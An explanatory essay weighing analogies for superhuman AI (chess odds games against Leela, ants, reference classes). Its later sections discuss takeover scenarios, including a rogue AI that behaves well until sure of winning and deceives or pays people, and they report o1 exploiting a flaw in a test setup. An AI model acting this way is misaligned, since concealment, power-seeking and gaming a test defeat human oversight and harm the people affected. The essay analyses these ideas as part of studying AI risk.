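# Choosing among analogies for superhuman AI: grandmasters, ants, gorillas, tools, corporations and past technologies

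## What analogies and reference classes are, and how they support a conclusion

Debates about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask what would happen if AI became far more capable than humans. Nobody has seen such a system, so people compare it to things they have seen. Comparing AI to a chess grandmaster playing a novice suggests that humans would lose a serious conflict, even if nobody could predict the moves. Comparing people to ants on a building site suggests that AI could wipe them out without disliking them. If AI is more like a tool, we should expect much less trouble, since a hammer has no plans. The comparison to corporations falls in between, since companies already do things that no single person can, and societies live with them, partly by regulating them. Other writers compare humans to gorillas, whose survival now depends largely on what people decide,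 or compare AI to earlier technologies. These comparisons support conflicting conclusions, and people tend to pick one that fits the conclusion they reach.

Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This excludes narrow systems such as chess programs, which have beaten world champions since the 1990s but can only play chess.

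As of December 2026, AI surpasses experts in some fields and falls short of them in others. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the AI developer Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. No AI is yet superhuman in the full sense, so people must reason about such AI from other cases or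 from the systems that exist now.

### The form of an analogical argument

An argument from analogy has a simple shape:

- B has property C.
- A is like B in the respects that matter to C.
- So A probably has C.

B is the source, the familiar thing, and A is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives nearly the same schema and adds that the premises usually support the conclusion, strongly or weakly, without guaranteeing it. In the ant comparison, the source is how humans treat ants, the target is how superhuman AI would treat humans, and C is harm through indifference.

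The hard part is deciding which respects matter to C, and counting similarities can't replace that judgment. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they will agree in the next one. But nobody knows how to count properties (is having a brain one property or fifty?), and the count changes with the method. The list is also never a random sample, because advocates of the comparison will list similarities and critics will list differences, which biases the count toward the view of whoever made the list.

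The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which counting similarities fails. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same formal properties as "has the same length as" among line segments: everything bears the relation to itself, if A bears it to B then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but the analogy gives no reason to think that line segments of the same length do too, because these formal properties have no bearing on why swans flock.

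The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, whose 1966 work shaped much of the later literature, set out analogies as tables to show what counting similarities leaves out. The table below shows the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
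| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (the inference) |

Hesse called the relations across each row horizontal. For example, Earth has a moon, and so does Mars. Vertical relations run down a column, from the known features to the one in question, C. Reid's table has plenty of horizontal relations, but they leave open whether having a moon helps a planet support life. To meet Hesse's causal condition, the shared features must have a causal relation to C in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could work in the target.

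That condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so Franklin predicted that it would attract lightning too. He had a strong correlation but knew of no cause that tied the twelve features to attraction by pointed metal, and he asked for an experiment.

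Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but loosens her other requirements. A good analogical argument needs a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and C. This can be a cause, a mathematical proof or some other dependable link. The argument also needs some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that breaks the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of an argument that fails this test: a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it, so a nation that gets new weapons will want to use them. The claim about children is fine, but play is harmless and needs little justification, while nations usually go to war after long deliberation and as a last resort. The link between having something and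 wanting to use it therefore does not carry over from toys to weapons.

Surface differences are a weaker objection. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The grandmaster comparison is therefore not refuted by the fact that a data centre looks nothing like a chess player. Yet a closer match in relations does not guarantee a better argument. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so this extra similarity makes the case for life on Mars today weaker than the case for life on ancient Mars.

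Suppose Rosa wants to know how much her used car will sell for, and her neighbour has just sold one for $9,000. Rosa's car is the same make and year, with the same mileage, condition, colour and accident history. She can expect about $9,000 from a similar buyer, because those factors set the price of a used car. If she adds that both cars have been parked on the same street and have the same brand of air freshener, these similarities give her no more reason to expect $9,000. If it turns out that her car was once in a serious crash, that one difference outweighs the matching make, year and mileage.

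Rosa's argument is strong because she knows roughly which factors determine the price. People who compare AI to ants or to tools don't know the equivalent factors, such as whether the way a more capable party treats a less capable one depends on the size of the gap, on what the stronger party wants, or on who built whom. Someone who knew this could go a long way toward describing a mechanism, which is a stated chain of causes from an AI's abilities to an outcome that others can examine without any analogy. A good enough general rule also makes the analogy unnecessary. If all beings with certain features behave in a certain way, and AI has those features, then AI will behave that way too.

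Analogies can still be useful when nobody knows the rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds for their effect on spasms when he noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an argument often concludes only that an idea deserves investigation, without giving it a degree of probability. A person could accept that the ant comparison makes disaster worth investigating and still have no idea whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 60%.

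### Three uses of an analogy

People use the same comparison for different purposes, and an objection that is fatal to one use can leave another untouched.

An analogy is illustrative when the speaker already has reasons for a claim and uses the analogy to explain it or help the listener picture it. Someone might argue that an AI pursuing almost any large goal would seek land and energy, and then add that a person building a house can kill the ants underneath without hating them. Removing the ants would make the argument harder to picture but no weaker.

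When someone uses an analogy as an argument, the comparison is itself a reason to believe the claim. An example is "We pay no attention to ants, so a much smarter AI would pay no attention to us." If the two cases are not alike in the way the argument needs, the claim loses that support. Critics of AI risk analogies complain that speakers offer them as illustrations and listeners take them as evidence.

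An analogy can also serve as one case in a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a new case is said to belong to and that people use to predict how it will turn out. Human treatment of ants, for example, could be one entry in a list of what happened whenever a more capable species lived alongside a less capable one. Unlike the other uses of analogy, this one requires looking for all the cases that fit, including those that turned out well, because a handful of chosen examples can't show how often an outcome occurs.

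### The outside view and the inside view

An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred within a reference class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of base rates. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert whose own guess had been in that range, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team continued anyway, and the book was ready eight years later.

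The team made its first estimates using what Kahneman calls the inside view, projecting forward from its own outline and finished chapters. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers a fluke and defends the outside view on more general grounds, provided that the reference class is "properly chosen".

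That condition was easy to meet for textbooks, because Fox was comparing teams that had set out to do the same job. Anyone who takes an outside view of superhuman AI has to decide what counts as the same job. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* criticizes the use of the term "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides the original one, which was to compute the probability of an event from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. A single vivid precedent is not an outside view in that original sense, because it provides no frequency.

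### One driver, two accident rates

Suppose that each year 8 in 100 drivers under 25 have an accident, compared with 2 in 100 drivers who have passed an advanced driving course. Ana is 23 and has passed the course. How likely is she to have an accident this year?

Both figures are correct, and Ana belongs to both classes. We could look instead at drivers under 25 who have passed the course, but the two rates do not determine the rate for that group. Young people who choose the course may be unusually careful, or many may take it because they have already crashed. Someone would have to collect the data, and even then the group would not reflect that Ana drives mostly at night, in an old car, in a city with bad roads. Each detail narrows the class, and with enough of them it contains only Ana, who has no accident rate for this year because the year has not happened yet.

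The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. The logician John Venn recognized this in the 1860s, observing that any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible for an insurer with millions of records, but it helps less when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, or when the narrowest class with reliable statistics leaves out the feature that matters most.

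The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as frequency. His remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of an accident is 8 in 100 given that a driver is under 25, and 2 in 100 given that a driver has passed the course, and those two statements do not contradict each other. This removes the paradox, but Ana's insurer still has to decide which conditions to use to set a single price.

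With superhuman AI, the choice of reference class is wider and the data are far worse. AI is a technology, and someone who puts it in that class will probably expect it to do more good than harm. Superhuman AI would also be a newcomer more capable than the present inhabitants, a class that suggests a worse outcome. If each side answers the other's class with its own and neither examines AI itself, they are playing "reference class tennis", a name from a 2012 exchange about whether to think of AI as a tool.

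### Begging the question

Sceptics often say that comparisons with ants or gorillas beg the question. In philosophy, an argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. (In everyday English, the phrase has come to mean "raise the question".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering people. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but defenders of the death penalty think executions are justified killing, so calling them "murder" assumes the point in dispute.

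It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with an argument that begs the question. The conclusion of any valid deductive argument is in some sense already present in the premises, so that can't be the fault. Fischer and Pendergraft (2013), in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, consider the idea that an argument begs the question when nobody would accept the premise without already believing the conclusion. They think this is not quite right, because it makes a point about evidence depend on the psychology of particular people. They propose instead that an argument begs the question when the person making it has no reason for the premise that is independent of the conclusion.

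A disputed premise is much more ordinary than one that begs the question. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) treats begging the question as a special case of using an unwarranted premise, and discusses a bank manager who asks a loan applicant for a reference. The applicant names a Mrs. Smith, whom the manager does not know. When the manager asks how she can be sure Mrs. Smith is trustworthy, the applicant vouches for her. The manager now has to trust the applicant in order to trust the reference, which was supposed to be the reason for trusting the applicant. If the manager had known Mrs. Smith and only doubted her judgment, the premise would still have been in dispute, but they could have looked at Mrs. Smith's record, and that evidence might have settled the matter either way.

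The wording of an argument does not always show which fault it has. Another of Ritola's examples is the argument that Jones is a bachelor because he has never married. The argument is perfectly good for a person who learned from municipal registers that Jones has never married. A second person uses the same words but reasons in a circle. This person assumed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot where that idea came from, and now offers it as proof that Jones is a bachelor.

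The same applies to the argument that superhuman AI would dominate humans because more intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones. A sceptic may doubt that intelligence matters this much, or that the rule covers AI. Either doubt disputes a premise, and both sides can bring evidence about it. Saying that the argument begs the question is a stronger objection, because it means the proponent's only reason for extending the rule to AI is a prior belief that AI would dominate. The objection fails if the proponent has another reason to extend it.

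## Whether superhuman AI would beat us as a chess grandmaster beats a novice

A novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use this point to answer people who think such an AI's behaviour is impossible to predict. Their example, on the book's website under *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Predicting its moves would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has, but predicting that it will beat you takes almost none. They expect that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

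Chess shows that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. This modest claim is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to worry about AI until somebody describes exactly how it would win. According to the blogger titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, went further. Miles reportedly thought it pointless to work through the details of a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI, because an amateur can't expect to beat a grandmaster.

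The strong claim is that superhuman AI would win a real conflict with us, and the modest claim does not establish it. We know that Stockfish will win because it has an enormous record of games, but humanity has no record of conflicts with superhuman AI. The chess comparison also assumes that the two sides are already opponents, so it is not evidence about whether an AI would want to fight us.

### What a rating gap means

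Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which summarize past results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the ratings give each player's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If two players have the same rating, the exponent is 0 and each expects 0.5. If a grandmaster rated 2500 plays a club player rated 1500, the exponent is (1500 − 2500) / 400 = −2.5. Since 10 to the power −2.5 is about 0.003, the grandmaster expects 1 / 1.003, or about 0.997. Over 1,000 games the club player would collect about three points.

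The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. With that gap, the best human would score about one point in 100 games. But the post also shows a position that a beginner can judge correctly and Stockfish can't. White has extra pieces but no way to break through, so the game is a draw, yet Stockfish rates White as winning until its search gets close to the point where the game ends under the rule limiting play to 50 moves without progress. Such positions are too rare to help a human opponent. The post concludes that an AI could likewise have silly weaknesses and still defeat us, which seems right, provided that we can't steer the conflict toward those weaknesses.

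*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) turns the comparison into a short story. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small American town, considers himself a top-tier player and gives himself a 40% chance against Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master (the title below grandmaster). A young woman named Tessa tells him that a 40% chance against a player rated 2400 would require a rating of 2330. Humman objects that no single number can sum up a chess player, because players are good at different tactics. Tessa agrees that strengths vary, but replies that ratings only need results to be roughly consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will probably beat C. Chess results meet that condition. Humman loses to Assi and blames luck, since he can't see what Assi did better. Later he tells Tessa that nothing can be truly smarter than a human, which moves the argument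 from chess to intelligence in general, where people dispute whether there is a single scale.

Humman also offers to team up with Assi, arguing that two heads are better than one, and Assi declines. Humman later defends the idea to Tessa by citing the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that a country can gain from trade even if it is better at making everything. Tessa gives an example in which a poor country needs an hour of labour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while a rich country needs two minutes for a sausage and one for a bun. If the rich country trades a bun for a sausage, the poor country saves an hour and the rich one saves a minute. The rich country loses that gain if shipping takes more than a minute of work, or if someone has to check the sausages for rot. Similarly, Assi would need longer to explain a position to Humman than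 to solve it alone. Some readers of the story complained that Humman is a caricature, while another said that people at Google DeepMind do offer comparative advantage as a reason to expect AI to turn out fine. Either way, Ricardo's law shows that trade with a weaker party can be worthwhile, but whether it is depends on how much time and effort the trade takes.

However, Assi and Humman start with the same sixteen pieces, whereas humanity and a new AI would not start out equal. The story therefore leaves out what may be the best reason to doubt the strong claim.

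### Giving the weaker player extra pieces

Chess players have long made uneven games interesting by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts with pieces missing. In 2023 titotal, whose official-scale rating would be about 1100, used odds to test Miles's argument. Stockfish's estimated rating at full strength was 3549, so the formula gave titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game.

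With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal lost only one game in ten by avoiding big mistakes and trading pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

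When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, it and titotal split the first four games evenly. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed roughly 30 more to win one. A rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms and win material back before the missing rook mattered. The few games in which Stockfish gave up only a knight were hopeless for titotal.

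These are small samples from one player, but the queen result was clear, and titotal drew the natural conclusion that there is always some level of resources at which superior intelligence isn't enough. A 2023 essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It puts AlphaZero, the program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play itself, at about 3500 Elo and a grandmaster at about 2500. It also uses grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. If a queen is worth nine pawns, losing it would cost AlphaZero 1,800 points and leave it at 1700, though the essay puts it at roughly 1500. The essay's figure reverses the original 1,000-point gap, so the grandmaster should score about 0.997 per game.

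### Leela's results at odds

Neither titotal nor the essay discussed a strong program trained for this kind of game. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, have since made several.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the two matches at knight odds that give the best before-and-after comparison. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a version of Leela that used an ordinary network, with six wins, two losses and two draws. By December the developers had switched to a network trained for odds, and Leela beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, with six wins, one loss and seven draws. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that between those matches an odds network won 14 of 18 unofficial games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had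 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move.

The table shows later results. Kaufman, who now helps run the Leela odds programs, gave the scores for Benjamin, Caruana and the queen-odds games in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion with Blass (2025). He gave Nakamura's scores in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The other rook-odds scores are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and Xiong's is from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A time control of 3+2 gives a player three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

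| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time control | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2473 | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, elite grandmaster | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world top 50, average rating 2714 | mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
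| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster rated over 2700 at fast chess | 3+1 | 14–20 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 on the website Lichess at one-minute chess | 1+0 | 363–83 |

A program of strength 1500 could not have produced these scores. Without its queen, Leela took 81% of the points in one-minute games against players who were very strong, even after adjusting for Lichess ratings in such games being far higher than official ones. Xiong did win at queen-for-knight odds, but he was the only player to win more games than he lost in a prize challenge that several other grandmasters also tried.

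The results also depend heavily on how long the human has to think. Kaufman compared Leela's rook-odds results at 3+2 with those in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes and Leela still moved at blitz speed. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and like one rated 2321 in the slow ones. He estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds. So a grandmaster with plenty of time would probably beat a program that was missing its queen. The 2023 essay may be right about who wins that match, but its margin looks far too large. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the queen-odds program's performance at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control, and the developers have improved the program since.

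titotal's Lichess rating of 1600 in slower games gives an expected score of about 0.09 against a rating of 2000, the bottom of that range, down from about 0.9 against Stockfish without its queen. Even 0.09 may be too high, because Kaufman has found that a given handicap helps weak players less. He estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a knight anyway.

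Some of the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs results from Lichess, suggests that people who start winning tend to move on to a harder setting, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The Jerusalem event is better evidence on both counts, because the players had hours to think and were playing for prize money. Nobody there won a game at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

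The chess engine Leela can still lose to a novice if its handicap is large enough. One person who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat it when it started without both bishops and both knights, though it took them about nine games.

### Why training for the handicap changed the result

An ordinary engine chooses its move assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. This works well from an equal position. When the engine is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so it has little reason to choose a messy position, where a human might go wrong, over a simple one that the human will win easily.

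Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If you choose at random, with equal chances, nobody can exploit you, but you also gain no advantage over an opponent who always throws rock. To beat that opponent you have to throw paper, which would lose to someone who expected it. When Leela plays at odds, it makes moves that a player of its own strength would punish, such as retreating a knight to avoid a trade or steering into strange pawn formations that few people have studied. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler thinks that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than creating and keeping tension.

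The developers taught Leela to do this by fine-tuning its network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players. The training also fixed a more basic problem with ordinary networks, which had learned from games that begin with all the pieces. When a bishop was missing, they seemed to evaluate the position as if the bishop were still there, overlooking weaknesses in the pawns.

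Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, isolated the effect of assuming a perfect opponent. Leela searches a tree of possible continuations, focusing more and more on the moves that look best for each side. Joshi kept this method for Leela's own moves but changed it for the opponent's. After a set number of visits, the search samples the opponent's replies in the proportions it had reached by that point, even if some turn out to be mistakes. The imagined opponent therefore stays fallible while Leela looks deeper. Joshi then had the standard and modified versions each play a fixed opponent at queen odds.

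| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made Leela play worse, because the simulated opponent got more computation too. Joshi's version kept improving as computation increased, and it raised the online programs' strength against humans by about 150 Elo points.

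Exploiting human error may be only part of the explanation. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He reports that the odds programs also do far better than normal engines against bots trained on human games.

In titotal's games, Stockfish was playing at odds, which nobody had built it to do, so the results understated what a program of similar strength could do without its queen. Someone who tests today's AI at a disadvantage and finds it harmless could underestimate the danger in the same way. But Leela's skill at ordinary chess did not turn into skill at odds by itself. People had to notice the problem, create the training games and change the search.

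### Whether chess is a good model

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee thinks chess is a poor model for the real world. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. But generals don't know what the enemy has, and experiments surprise even the best scientists. Smarter people can think of better experiments, but running them still takes time and money.

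The history of Leela gives this objection some support. A chess program can play a training game in seconds and lose it without consequence, and the odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. An AI that wanted to seize power could not practice this way, because people would probably notice the first attempt and respond. But it could prepare in other ways. One of titotal's readers pointed out that an AI trained on most of what people have written would know a great deal about its opponents before the conflict began.

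A common reply to Lee's kind of objection is that a messier world should help the stronger side. Any careful adult can draw against a perfect player in tic-tac-toe, because there is so little to know. Chess has far more possibilities, and even the best humans lose to the strongest programs. A comment on the 2023 essay proposes extending this comparison to the board game Go, and then to the real world. The essay stressed how familiar AlphaZero's chess looks. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that humans have played for centuries, and found no secret shortcut to victory. The commenter Matt Clancy suggested that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas, and that Go would be a better test because it is said to have many more possible strategies.

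The odds games fit this reply. At least within chess, the better player benefits from having more possibilities. Leela does best when it keeps pieces on the board and the position complicated, and the near-beginner who beat it found that once most of the pieces were gone, they could check each of Leela's few options in turn.

The advantage from greater ability may not keep growing without limit. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that large systems such as companies and countries are chaotic. When predicting far enough ahead, they argue, even a brilliant forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb, so very elaborate plans stop helping. They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams, in which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned much less.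 Lee similarly notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but politicians who were less gifted at science kept the power.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares humans with other humans, who differ far less than the gap Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and because neither Fermi nor Turing was trying to take over a government. The argument from chaos is better, but its strength depends on how far ahead a hostile AI would have to plan. Running a country well for 20 years might take more foresight than anyone can have, but breaking into a computer system takes much less foresight, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans at hacking.

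Barak and Edelman, like Lee, answer that humans would have AI too. They think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and humans who use AI tools for short-term work such as engineering. Lee says that anyone can get about an even chance against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects rival companies to be only months apart, so a rogue AI would face humans advised by the second-best AI.

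In chess this works because the copy has no stake in who wins. Lee needs the real-world copy to be on our side, and he thinks developers will be able to give copies different goals through further training or instructions. Yet earlier in the same review, he accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people won't be able to make AI models reliably follow instructions or put human values first. The two positions are compatible if imperfect control is enough for an adviser, since people can compare its advice with that of other systems. But if the copies share the rogue AI's aims, or mislead us for reasons of their own, having more of them doesn't help. Lee's best objection to the chess comparison therefore depends on how well people can control AI, and chess provides no evidence about that.

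### What the extra pieces stand for

The missing queen stands for everything that people would have and a new AI would not. There are billions of humans, and they own the money, the factories and the weapons. They also control the electricity and the data centers that the AI runs on. As titotal puts it, it is hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm. Lee likewise argues that a small difference in skill can decide a chess game because the armies start equal, while a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than humans.

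Nobody knows how many chess pieces this lead is worth. It would have to be much more than titotal's 30%, since human generals have often beaten larger armies. It might be worth much more than a queen if all the world's governments acted together against an AI that still depended on them for power.

A lead in material is safer in chess than a lead in resources is in life. Chess pieces never change sides, but an AI could pay people, deceive them or persuade them to help it. A chess player also can't invent a new kind of piece halfway through the game, whereas a side that is good at technology might build a weapon the other side has never seen. Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, and even so, the human's time to think was worth about 600 rating points at rook odds. An AI in a real conflict would not have to wait, so people might be playing the equivalent of one-minute chess.

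Chess also has a fixed starting point, and both players know when the game has begun. titotal's scenario assumes that people catch a rogue AI early, while they still have nearly all the resources. A reader replied that catching it is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a capable AI would behave well until it was sure of winning. But humans could shut down a suspicious system without proving that it had done anything wrong, and chess has no equivalent move.

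The resources each side has in a conflict would therefore depend partly on what people did beforehand. When Leela starts a game without its queen, its opponent never gives the queen back. Companies and governments, however, may well give a capable AI access to money, laboratories and computer networks because they find it useful. If they do, the human lead could shrink well before any conflict starts.

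## Whether superhuman AI would treat us as we treat ants

The comparison with chess leaves open whether an AI would be hostile to us. People who compare humanity to ants usually want to show that an AI could destroy us without being hostile. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the physicist Stephen Hawking's answers to questions from Reddit users. Hawking thought the danger of AI came from its competence much more than from malice. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, the ants will drown.

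The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made the same comparison in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), a TED talk with more than six million views on TED's website. He observed that people sometimes step over ants on the sidewalk, yet kill them without hesitation when putting up a building. He worries about machines so much more competent than we are that even a slight difference between their goals and ours could destroy us.

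People use the ant analogy to support three separate claims: that AI would be indifferent to us, that it would have no reason to trade with us, and that it would have options we can't conceive of, just as an ant can't conceive of a dam.

### Harm without hatred

The dam example shows that one party can destroy another without hating it, but it doesn't show whether AI would be indifferent to us. People's indifference to ants may not come from the gap in intelligence. People pamper dogs and eat pigs, though few would say that dogs are much smarter.

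Ants also had no part in making humans, whereas companies build and train AI. This gives the companies a chance to make AI care about us, just as people might care about ants if ants had designed the human brain. How much this difference helps us depends on how well the training works, which we can't learn from the comparison with ants.

Hawking used the ants only as an illustration, since he had another reason to worry. A biologist objected that species compete for resources because they evolved to reproduce, and that AI did not evolve that way. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goal. But he argued, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal.

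Harris relies more heavily on the ant analogy. He says that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI will arrive must find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that we will keep improving our machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. These are reasons to expect AI to surpass us, but they leave open how it would treat us, since all three could be true even if the AI were devoted to human welfare.

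Taken literally, the comparison suggests a milder fate than the one Harris fears, since builders destroy the nests in their way and ants elsewhere survive. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes his remark about killing ants but omits the one about stepping over them. The omission matters because stepping over an ant barely inconveniences a walker, and sparing Earth might inconvenience an AI very little too.

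Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates how little. Suppose an AI surrounds the sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and is at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight it receives is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

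The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

This defeats the argument that AI would leave us alone just because the solar system is big. It also suggests that a weak preference for sparing us might be enough to save us, if the AI had one, since even someone who steps over an ant must care about it at least slightly.

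The ant analogy doesn't explain why an AI would want all the sunlight, since people who remove one anthill don't usually go on to remove all the others. Yudkowsky's explanation is that companies train AI to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model o1 a security test in which it had to break into software to get a secret text, but the software failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup and used it to start the software and make it output the text. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

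However, o1 persistently pursued a limited goal, and extra sunlight would not have helped once it had the text. Yudkowsky replies that training will probably give an AI many unplanned goals, including at least one that it can always advance a little further by using more energy. This claim is about what training produces, so the evidence for it has to come from AI.

### What a million ants could do for $5

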